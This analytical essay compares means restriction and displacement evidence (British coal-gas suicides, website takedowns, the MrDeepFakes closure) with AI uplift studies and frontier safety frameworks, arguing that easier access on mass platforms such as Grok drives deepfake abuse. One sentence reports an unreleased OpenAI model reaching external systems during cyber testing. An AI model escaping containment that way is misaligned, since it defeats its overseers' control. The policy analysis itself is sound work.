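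In the late 1950s, the gas piped into British homes contained carbon monoxide, and poisoning by this gas accounted for about half of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then began making gas from oil instead of coal, and later switched to natural gas, which contains no carbon monoxide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, a drop of 35%, while suicides in most other European countries kept rising.

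The yearly figures that Felson and Clarke reproduce make it possible to check how far other methods took the place of gas:

| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1968 | 4,584 | 988 | 3,596 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

How much of the fall in gas suicides was offset by other methods depends on the years compared. Between 1963 and 1975, suicides by other methods rose by 324, offsetting 14% of the fall. Between 1958 and 1977, they rose by 1,275, offsetting 48%. The 48% figure probably overstates substitution, because more than half of the rise in other methods came before 1963, by which time gas suicides had fallen by only 269. *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, by Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, reports a partial offset from drug overdoses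 among women and younger men, and no immediate increase in other methods.

Felson and Clarke explain that switching to other methods was limited because gas was already in most homes and needed no preparation. Every other method took more planning or resolve, or was out of reach for some people. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* that many suicide attempts are impulsive. A delay can therefore be enough to prevent a death.

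Results in other countries were less clear. In the Netherlands, where gas had accounted for about a fifth of suicides, the overall rate rose by 31% between 1962 and 1973, according to figures Lim and colleagues collected. In Scotland, gas had accounted for nearly half, yet the overall rate fell by only 10%. *Crime as Opportunity* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1989) examined whether a general rise in suicide had hidden the benefit in both countries. Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators* used regression analysis and found signs of switching to other methods in the Netherlands but not in Scotland. It also found that American men may have moved to another method that was becoming more available.

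Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of restricting access to poisons and found no equivalent shift to other methods. Results were most promising where the poison was both lethal and common. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), the latest overview, covers 20 systematic reviews and concludes that several kinds of restriction work, though it rates 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality. One of the measures, a limit on how much paracetamol a shop can sell in one pack, is almost purely an inconvenience, since a buyer can visit several shops. It reduced hospital admissions for self-poisoning, but its effect on deaths was mixed.

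Building AI into mass platforms makes access easier, so the reverse case matters too. *Suicide epidemics* covers three periods in England and Wales and Taiwan when suicide by gassing became more common. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, the rate of these suicides rose by 7.4 per 100,000, while the rate for all other methods fell by only 0.9. If gassing had mainly replaced other methods, the two changes would have been similar in size. Economic hardship could have raised the total, but it would probably have raised suicides by other methods as well. The overall rate rose in five of the six series, which counts against the idea that people simply switch to an easier means. The exception was women in England and Wales from 1975 to 1992, whose suicides by other methods fell by about half.

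The comparison with image abuse has limits. A suicidal crisis may pass before someone finds another method, whereas a person who wants a sexual image of a colleague can come back to the idea next week. Making the gas non-lethal also removed the method for everyone, however persistent, which is a larger change than adding a paywall or a few extra clicks.

### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists have looked for displacement in many kinds of prevention projects, such as better locks, redesigned stations and stricter identity checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises the review by Guerette and Bowers (2009), who listed every test for displacement in 102 evaluations.

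| Where crime might have moved | Tests | Found displacement | Found the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| **All** | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls where nobody intervened, perhaps because offenders overestimate how far the new measures reach.

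The 26% is a share of tests, not of crimes, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of prevented crime reappeared. A test that found a slight shift counts the same as one that found a large shift. In the 13 studies where Guerette and Bowers could make the comparison, the projects on average prevented more crime than they moved to other places. Evaluators may miss displacement when offenders move to another jurisdiction or to an offence that victims rarely report. Switching from one image tool to another is a change of method, which only 49 tests measured.

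According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends mainly on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with alternatives, and how close those alternatives are. Career offenders look for new opportunities and learn new skills if they have to, while opportunistic ones are more likely to stop. If the local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant one. After police closed off a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had done the work only because it was an easy way to make money.

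Online, another website is usually as easy to reach as the first, and the same skills work on both. An offender who knows where to look should therefore find it easier to switch than a burglar or a shoplifter would. This may not be true of someone who came across a function in an app they already used and knows of no other.

### When companies or police close a website

Takedowns of criminal services online have mostly had short-lived effects. Booters are websites that knock other sites offline for a fee by flooding them with traffic. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) describes a takedown in December 2018 that closed eight booters and significantly reduced attacks, but only for a few weeks. Customers of the closed booters tended to move to others. A cheap advertising campaign in Britain, which showed legal warnings to people searching for booters, had a longer effect. Attacks on British targets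 stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the apparent effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped. The adverts reached people who were still looking for a booter, whereas takedowns mostly affect existing customers.

*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) looked directly at how committed and casual users responded when Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, was disrupted. In September 2022 the internet company Cloudflare and several others withdrew the services that kept the forum online, and it went down twice for about a week. Some members moved to its Telegram channels during the outages, but activity on the main rival forum did not increase significantly. By the end of the year, activity on Kiwi Farms was about half what it had been.

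Vu and colleagues divided earlier members into a core of 5,159 people, who had written about 80% of the posts, and 52,430 casual users. After the disruption, 49% of the core posted again, compared with 13% of the casual users. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears that obstacles mainly stop casual users, because the two groups together include everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of the casual users who didn't return must have lost interest years earlier. A fair test would start with people who were posting just before the disruption and compare how many of them left with how many leave in an ordinary four months. The halving of activity is better evidence that the obstacles mattered, though it doesn't show who stopped.

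Closing a site can also make it better known, even while making it harder to reach. Searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold when Cloudflare acted, and nearly 1,500 apparent newcomers had posted by the end of the year.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was the best-known site for sexual deepfakes. By November 2023 it hosted 43,000 videos with a total of more than 1.5 billion views, according to research cited in NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The site itself arose from displacement, launching a week after Reddit banned a deepfake community in 2018.

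On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later, the deepfake porn site MrDeepFakes closed, saying that a "critical service provider" had cut it off and that it had lost data. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported at the time that the reason was unknown.

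*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened next on three other sites. Website A is a large pornography forum with a section for deepfakes, and Website B is an image-sharing site where users tag their own posts. The researchers do not name either site, to avoid sending it visitors. The third is 4chan's Adult Requests board, where 86.1% of the 1,000 opening posts the researchers read were requests for sexual deepfakes. Cui and colleagues later studied the same board.

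Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used a synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened without the event. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because all three sites might have been growing anyway.

They began with a weekly series, such as posts in Website A's deepfake section, and a pool of comparison series from other pornographic sections of the same site. A computer then searched for a weighted average of the comparison series that followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before 28 April. The weights cannot be negative and have to add up to 1. Keeping them fixed, the researchers continued the weighted average for the 23 weeks after the House vote. The estimated effect in week t is the gap

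actual posts in week t − Σ (weight of section j × posts in section j in week t).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deepfake section has 100 posts a week and two other sections have 60 and 140. Weighted equally, those two also average 100. If they later rise to 70 and 150, we would expect the deepfake section to have 110 posts. If it has 150, the gap is 40.

Such a gap could be due to chance, so the researchers repeated the procedure for each comparison section as if the event had affected it. For every section, they calculated the ratio of the squared gaps after 28 April to those before. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of the 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, which is the lowest this test can give however large the effect.

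| Site and series | Average weekly gap | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737.1 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111.2 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, posts tagged AI-generated | +102.7 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active contributors of such posts | +11.1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Website B, posts tagged as fakes | +17.0 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
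| Website B, posts tagged as celebrities | −64.8 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, posts on the requests board | +3,294.2 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The gaps equal about half of Website A's average weekly deepfake posts over the study period, a third of the posts on the 4chan board, and just over a tenth of Website B's AI-generated posts. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity stayed at or above the expected level on all three sites, and that the law and the closure moved it around without suppressing it. The one negative result, for celebrities on Website B, could easily be due to chance, but it could also mean some users changed their tags.

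The 4chan result is the least certain. With only ten series to compare, the result could not have reached the usual 0.05 significance threshold. The site had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so users were still returning on the event date. The 3,294 extra posts include replies and finished images as well as new requests.

### Whether the closure caused the increase

The law and the closure came too close together for the method to separate their effects, which may have been opposite. Closing a site sends its users elsewhere and raises activity on the remaining sites, while a new criminal law might discourage people from posting. Activity rose overall, but it might have risen more without the law. There was little sign of enforcement, however. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on any of the sites, and as far as they could tell, Website A had no procedure for removing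 images.

The closure does not easily explain the change on Website A, where posts in the deepfake section began to diverge from the expected level in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. When the researchers moved the event date back to 16 March, a British deadline for websites to assess the risk of illegal content, the average gap in posts barely changed, at 762.7, but the ratio used to rank the sections rose from 79 to 635. Part of that increase occurred because the earlier date removes several weeks of divergence from the "before" period, but it also confirms that the break came early. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one, though post counts cannot confirm either explanation.

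A simpler possibility is that AI images were becoming more popular for other reasons. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the spread of deepfake generators to easier access, and ChatGPT's new image generator drew a great deal of attention to AI pictures in late March 2025. The comparison sections contain mostly ordinary pornography, so they would not reflect a boom in AI tools, and a synthetic control built from them would count the boom as an effect of the law and the closure.

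The size of the increase also suggests that displacement explains only part of it. MrDeepFakes had accumulated 48,734 posts over seven years, an average of about 134 a week. Even if all of that activity had moved to Website A, it would explain less than a fifth of the 737 extra weekly posts there. MrDeepFakes had 1,880 contributors in its lifetime, while Website A's excess of newly active contributors totals more than 2,500 over 23 weeks. Some of those are repeat counts, because the study counts anyone who returns after two months of silence as new. MrDeepFakes may also have been busier in its last year than on average, and a video posted there took more work than a typical image post. Still, much of the growth probably came from people who had never posted on MrDeepFakes.

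The American law may also have affected the comparison sections, because it covers real intimate images as well as fake ones, and users in some of those sections share material from people's paid accounts. If those users became more cautious, the expected level for deepfakes would be too low and the gap too large.

### Casual and committed users

None of this contradicts a large access effect. The closure removed a library of videos and a community, but the tools for making deepfakes stayed where they were. In the threshold model, a closure matters only if the next easiest route is noticeably harder. If d₁ is the difficulty of the route that closed and d₂ that of the easiest one left, the share of people who stop is

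F(d₂) − F(d₁),

where F(x) is again the share whose limit is x or lower. For domestic gas, d₂ was much higher than d₁. For someone who already knew several deepfake forums, the two were almost the same, so nearly everyone should have carried on.

The people in the study were also among the most committed. To post in Website A's deepfake section, someone has to find the forum, register to see the section, and have images to share. The threshold model predicts that such people will get past a new obstacle, but it does not predict that the obstacle will bring in new contributors. If the rise in newly active users was a response to the closure, something else must have contributed, such as the kind of publicity that drew newcomers to Kiwi Farms.

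Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted only contributors. They argue that total engagement probably grew even more than their counts show, since rising requests suggest a growing audience. But the numbers of contributors and viewers could move in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 people post on a site and 99,000 only look. If the site closes and all the posters move elsewhere but half the viewers give up, counts of posts will show no decline even though the number of users has almost halved.

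A small access effect would also produce the results seen on these three sites. If almost everyone who used MrDeepFakes was determined, viewers would have moved as readily as posters. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know what happened to occasional visitors.

Weekly visitor numbers for MrDeepFakes and every comparable site, before and after May 2025, would show whether the total audience shrank. Commercial traffic estimates may be accurate enough for this. Vu and colleagues compared one company's estimates with traffic records they had collected themselves and found a correlation of 0.83. But site totals can't show whether a site's new visitors were the people who had lost access to another.

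Browsing records from a panel of volunteers could show whether people who visited MrDeepFakes went elsewhere after it closed. Researchers would divide those who visited in the months before the closure into frequent and occasional visitors, then check how many in each group used any similar site or tool in the following two months. They would need the same figures for an earlier period when the site was open, to account for people who would have stopped anyway. If most frequent visitors reappeared elsewhere and most occasional ones did not, the added difficulty would be holding back a large group. If both groups reappeared at similar rates, the effect of access would be small, at least for viewing.

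Making images needs to be studied separately from viewing them, because people condemn it more and may respond differently to obstacles. X and xAI have some of the necessary data from January 2026. Their records should show which free users received the message asking them to subscribe, how many images each had requested before, and whether they then paid, went to Grok's own site or stopped making requests. Users who had made one image met the same obstacle on the same night as users who had made 50, so their responses can be compared. Comparing requests, including those the new filters blocked, would keep the change in safeguards from distorting the result. The records would not show who left for another company's tool, so X would also need data from a browsing panel to find out how many people had stopped making images altogether.

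## What uplift evaluations measure and what they leave out

Before releasing a powerful model, some AI developers check whether it would help people do something dangerous. The most realistic of these checks are uplift studies, which compare how well people carry out a task with the AI and without it. Because the researchers choose who takes part and ask all of them to try, these studies don't measure how many more people would attempt the task if the AI were easy to access. An image editor could therefore show almost no uplift and still cause a surge in abuse.

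### How an uplift study works

Researchers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. For example, someone with no laboratory training might try to make a biological weapon. They then design a safe task that needs similar skills and recruit people who resemble the imagined attacker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) stresses that the task must represent a procedure someone would use under a reasonable threat model.

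The researchers then randomly assign the participants to two groups. One group gets the AI as well as existing tools, such as search engines and online videos, while the other gets only the existing tools. Both groups have the same task, equipment and time. Assessors judge who succeeded without knowing which group each person was in.

Uplift is either the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁ / p₀, where p₁ is the share of people who succeed with the AI and p₀ is the share who succeed without it. If 30 of 100 people succeeded with the AI and 20 of 100 without it, the uplift would be 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. Because participants were randomly assigned to have the AI or not, any gap too large to be a coincidence must come from having it.

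Researchers use "uplift" in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), safety researchers mean an increase in what people can do, with a focus on whether it creates risk, while researchers who study human performance mean any measurable gain in output. The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

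Uplift studies in real laboratories are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small. *Measuring skill-based uplift* predicts that most will be too small for conventional tests of statistical significance, and argues that researchers should combine the numbers with observations of what participants do.

### Two studies of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked alone on five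 tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main outcome was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Those with AI also succeeded about six days earlier.

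Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore suggests a modest benefit but is also consistent with no benefit.

The trial also can't rule out a substantial benefit for the full sequence, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

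A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used no physical laboratory. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written and multiple-choice biology tests over two months. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one longer coding task each. Because participants could not fail through clumsy handling of equipment, the design isolates knowledge and reasoning better than the laboratory trial, but its tasks are further from a real attack. It is also hard to generalise from ten people to novices as a whole, even if each person answers many questions.

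### What the design holds fixed

An uplift study measures one term in the volume formula well, the share of attempts that succeed. Researchers set the number of people exposed by deciding how many to recruit. They also push the share who attempt the task as close to 100% as they can, because people who don't try provide no information about success. Hong and colleagues, for example, paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

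They also removed most of the friction. Participants in both groups had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials, and a computer with the permitted tools ready to use. The AI models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so safeguards had little effect. These choices make sense for measuring what a model adds to a person's abilities, but they also mean that the results would have been the same whether the developers had put the models on an obscure website or on the home screen of every phone.

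The following example uses invented numbers. A platform with a million users plans to add an image editor with weak safeguards. Researchers recruit 200 adults and ask each to make a sexualised image of a model who has agreed to it. Of the 100 who use an existing nudify site, 90 succeed, compared with 91 of the 100 who use the new editor. The uplift is one percentage point, or a ratio of 1.01, and could well be due to chance.

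The platform then launches the editor. The table counts images of people who have not consented, whichever tool was used, so users who merely switch from the nudify site to the editor do not add to the total.

| | Before launch | After launch | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Share who attempt | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |
| Attempts per person in a month | 2 | 2 | 1 |
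| Share of attempts that succeed | 90% | 91% | 1.01 |
| **Abusive images in a month** | 1,800 | 18,200 | 10.1 |

Misuse rises tenfold, almost entirely because of the two terms the study held fixed. Anyone who multiplied the existing volume by the measured uplift would have predicted 1,820 images.

The study is equally consistent with other outcomes. If the additional people were much less interested and only 0.2% of the million made an attempt, the total would be 3,640 images, about double. If nobody new tried, it would be 1,820. An uplift close to zero is therefore not evidence for or against a large access effect.

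Recording how long each person took would help a little. If the nudify site took half an hour and the editor took a minute, the researchers would know that the editor saved time. But they would still have to guess how many people the half-hour would deter, and they would miss the time it takes to find a site, because they gave participants the tool.

One result from the laboratory trial suggests that AI can affect whether people attempt a task as well as whether they succeed. Participants chose which tasks to work on, and a larger share of those with AI started them. Hong and colleagues think that AI may help people past early barriers, such as working out which approach to take and what materials they need. But everyone in the trial had already agreed to spend the summer on these tasks, so their willingness to start another one is a poor guide to how many people would decide on their own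 to misuse AI.

### Which harms the developers' frameworks cover

Uplift matters to developers mainly because of their frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out how they will identify and reduce catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such a policy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that legislation now uses these frameworks as a reference, so lawmakers may carry over the frameworks' omissions.

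OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets the lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This is close to what an uplift study measures.

OpenAI tracks a capability in this way only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Sexual deepfakes could arguably meet every criterion except severity. A risk is net new if people could not already have produced the outcome with older tools, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Millions of sexualised images made by ordinary users for free would seem to qualify, and nobody can reliably recall an image once others have copied it. But OpenAI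 counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It leaves lesser harms to its wider "safety stack".

OpenAI wrote its second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. It covers cyberattacks, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. It sets a lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Even if each of the 3 million sexualised images in the CCDH estimate had caused a loss of $1,000, the $3 billion total would not meet that bar, because it would have come from many separate incidents.

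The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has misuse levels for CBRN, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, alongside a section on AI research and misalignment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 version, explains that at these capability levels, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes further measures.

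xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June, nearly six months after the surge on X. Its four main risk domains are CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Sexual deepfakes are not one of them, although the framework recognises harm to fundamental rights and allows xAI to add other risks.

| Developer | Harms with thresholds or a risk domain of their own | What applies to other harms | Where deployment comes in |
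|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement; the second framework adds manipulation and loss of control | Wider "safety stack" | Significant new features can require a new assessment |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Usage Policy and research on societal impacts | The recommended standard for weapons covers use through the company's products |
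| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Google's AI Principles | Measures to reduce misuse after deployment |
| xAI | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Training to decline clearly criminal requests | Integrations that materially raise risk can prompt a new evaluation |

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates version 1.1 of Meta's policy, the Frontier AI Framework, to July 2025. OpenAI says Meta's framework helped inform its own five criteria, which suggests a similar focus on severe harms. When Meta let people use strangers' Instagram photos in AI images in 2026, it relied on protections built into the product to prevent sexual images.

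These documents do address reach and product design. OpenAI's policy requires another assessment if a significant new feature means the previous one no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI and xAI both say they consider a model's release and distribution strategy when choosing safeguards. xAI's clause on integrations could almost describe the "Edit Image" button. But a new assessment would normally test whether the feature makes a listed catastrophe more likely, and a photo-editing button does not help anyone build weapons.

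xAI's clause also says only that the company "may" carry out an evaluation. xAI had already published a risk management framework in August 2025, four months before the button appeared, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) later gave the company a failing grade for safety overall. The wording of the new clause is therefore weak evidence of what xAI would do before another launch of this kind.

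### The case for the narrower focus

It makes sense for a catastrophic-risk framework to concentrate on capability, because someone who wants to make a biological weapon faces obstacles much greater than the inconvenience of opening a chatbot. In the laboratory trial, more than 93% of both groups failed to complete the central tasks, even though participants had up to 156 hours each and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

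In the threshold model, easier access matters when it removes a large part of a task's total difficulty. Cutting half an hour from a 156-hour task shortens it by about 0.3%, and hardly anyone's limit is likely to fall in that gap. By contrast, cutting the time to make an image from 30 minutes to one is a 97% reduction. For this reason alone, building AI into mass platforms should have a far smaller effect on the number of people who try to make a biological weapon than on the number who make sexual deepfakes.

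The claim that only a few people matter needs more care. If n people independently attempt a catastrophic act and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten people try (n) and each has a 0.1% chance of success (p), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. That risk rises to about 2% if AI doubles each person's chance of success, or if ten more people try. When attempts are rare, a proportional increase in n adds about as much risk as the same increase in p. An uplift study can estimate only p, so developers need another source for n. The effort an attack takes is a reason to expect that building AI into mass platforms will leave n almost unchanged, but the small number of attackers is not.

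Skill may also be less of a barrier than experts expect. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult for people who had never been shown how by a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it. This supports running uplift studies on particular tasks instead of relying on intuition. It also means the argument from skill has to be checked again as models improve, because when AI lowers one barrier, the remaining ones, including access, matter more.

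Cyberattacks fit the argument less well than biological weapons do. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks includes the danger that a model could automate existing attacks and increase their volume. An automated attack may need very little of the attacker's time, so saving a few steps could remove a large share of the total effort. The risk model by Murray and colleagues showed that a change in the number of attackers can matter as much as a change in their success rate.

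Developers can also reply that other teams deal with product abuse. Anthropic says this explicitly, referring other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. This division of labour is reasonable in principle, because experts in testing for weapons risks may know little about harassment. It seems to have worked tolerably well at OpenAI, whose image generator produced far more pictures than Grok without a comparable surge in visible abuse.

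A framework that excludes product abuse is defensible only if someone else at the company estimates how many people will misuse a feature and has the authority to delay it. That approach failed at X and xAI, which never considered in their privacy and risk assessments how many people might misuse @Grok. A usage policy may not be enough, since a company can forbid sexual deepfakes without predicting or counting them.

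### Marginal risk

Researchers can also ask how much risk a technology adds to the world, rather than how much uplift it gives a person. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) develops this idea for open models, whose weights anyone can download. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible.

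Their method has six steps, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The table applies these steps to an image editor on a social network, a case they did not design the method for.

| Step | Applied to an embedded image editor |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A user sexualises a photo of someone they know, and mutual acquaintances see the result |
| Establish the existing risk | Nudify sites already attract tens of millions of visitors a month |
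| Establish the existing defences | Criminal law, removal by platforms, and the friction of finding and paying for a site |
| Give evidence of marginal risk | The change in abusive images across all tools after the launch |
| Assess how hard it is to defend against the added risk | Filters can block many requests, but the person in the photo may never know about the others |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | How many users would have gone elsewhere, and how many images stay private |

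The estimate of marginal risk depends on what the analyst compares in the fourth step. If the analyst compares the images that each tool can produce, the marginal risk of the editor in the earlier example is close to zero, because the nudify site can make the same images. But the editor adds 16,400 images a month if the comparison is of the number people do produce. Kapoor and colleagues' definition supports the second comparison, because it refers to an increase in risk to society.

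They found that the evidence of marginal risk was weak for several kinds of misuse, and called for more empirical work. Weak evidence doesn't show that the risk is small, especially when nobody has collected the counts needed to measure it.

Developers use the term "marginal risk" more narrowly. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must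 also remain stronger than the other developer's.

Both companies wrote these rules for catastrophic risks. The same reasoning would be risky for an embedded image editor. If most of a platform's users have never visited the poorly guarded tools already available, the existence of those tools does little to reduce the harm that the new editor adds, even if the platform could truthfully argue that its editor is no more capable.

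### Evaluating the model in its setting

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed a broader approach, based on the principle from system safety engineering that context determines whether a capability causes harm. They divide evaluation into three layers, which cover the system's capabilities, what happens when people interact with it, and its effect on the wider systems it becomes part of, such as society or the economy.

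For Grok's image editing, first-layer tests would check how realistic the edited photos are and which requests the model refuses. Second-layer tests would observe what people do when they come across the function, including whether they think of using it on someone else's photo. Third-layer tests would include counting the people targeted and checking whether women stop posting pictures of themselves. First-layer tests could have found that Grok complied with simple requests to undress people, but not whether thousands or millions of people would make those requests.

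Uplift studies belong partly to the second layer because they involve real people, but they cover only people already trying to do the harmful task. Weidinger and colleagues found in 2023 that most safety evaluations still tested capabilities. Their framework shows where to look for other effects, but not how large they will be.

Records of actual misuse also provide evidence about context. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024) collects reported cases and sorts them by tactic. It separates cases in which people exploited what an AI system can do from attacks on the system itself. It divides the first group by whether the output showed a real person and whether it was static or part of a live interaction. For example, impersonating a politician on a call and running an invented persona are separate tactics.

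Researchers found that most of the recorded misuse relied on easily accessible capabilities. This is consistent with the idea that ease of access drives misuse, but does not establish it. Suppose that a million people use an easy function, 10,000 use a difficult one, and one in 1,000 of each group misuses it. The easy function then accounts for 1,000 of the 1,010 cases, or 99%, even though its users are no more likely to misuse it. However, the easy function may have more users partly because it is easy, in which case easier access would still have increased the total.

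The records also depend on what journalists and researchers notice. Marchal and colleagues searched for the names of AI systems together with words such as "misuse" and "harass", which would miss abuse that nobody had written about. A public deepfake of a celebrity is more likely to appear than a private one of a colleague, and a failed attempt to make a weapon may not appear at all. The study is therefore better evidence of which kinds of misuse occur than of how common each is.

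### Developments since 2024

Researchers have since made more progress with testing individual users than with measuring effects on a whole population. They have run the two biology studies and begun to set standards for such tests. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that testing a model by itself can't capture harms that emerge over a long interaction with a person. It calls for routine experiments with human participants, coordinated through government AI safety institutes. Its central question is, "Does the model meaningfully increase the harmful actions users can perform?" Even a perfect answer would leave open how many users would perform those actions, which matters when AI is built into a mass platform.

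OpenAI partly accepts this point for harmful manipulation. It says in its governance framework that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best handled by monitoring after deployment instead of by testing the model beforehand. Sexual deepfakes are similar, because much of the danger depends on how many people use the tool and who sees the results. xAI also lists social media among the places it may check for patterns of use after a release.

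It is unclear whether product abuse will be more prominent in the next generation of frameworks. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had prompted the change by reaching external systems during internal cyber testing, which is a containment problem, not one of public access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed protection against misuse "at scale" as part of releasing a model to the public, alongside measures for research and internal use.

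Monitoring can capture the factors that an uplift study leaves out, because it covers people who chose to use the tool on their own. But the company learns of abuse only after it has begun, so the benefit depends on how quickly the company acts. In Grok's case, X took 11 days to restrict image requests, counting from when the companies say they learned of the problem.

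## Testing the effect of access before and during a launch

A company adding an AI function to its platform can measure how much easier access raises misuse before most users have the function, because it decides who gets it first. Software companies routinely release a feature to a random share of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Testing the function this way would avoid the main problem with the before-and-after data on Grok, where publicity and safeguards changed along with access.

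### What to count

An attempt here means a request to sexualise a real person without their consent, whether or not it produces an image. Five counts would separate the main ways misuse can grow.

| Count | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Attempts | How much people want to misuse the function |
| Blocked attempts | How much of this the safeguards stop |
| Completed images | How much abusive material people make |
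| Distinct users who attempt | Whether a rise comes from new abusers or existing ones |
| Distinct people targeted | How many people the abuse affects |

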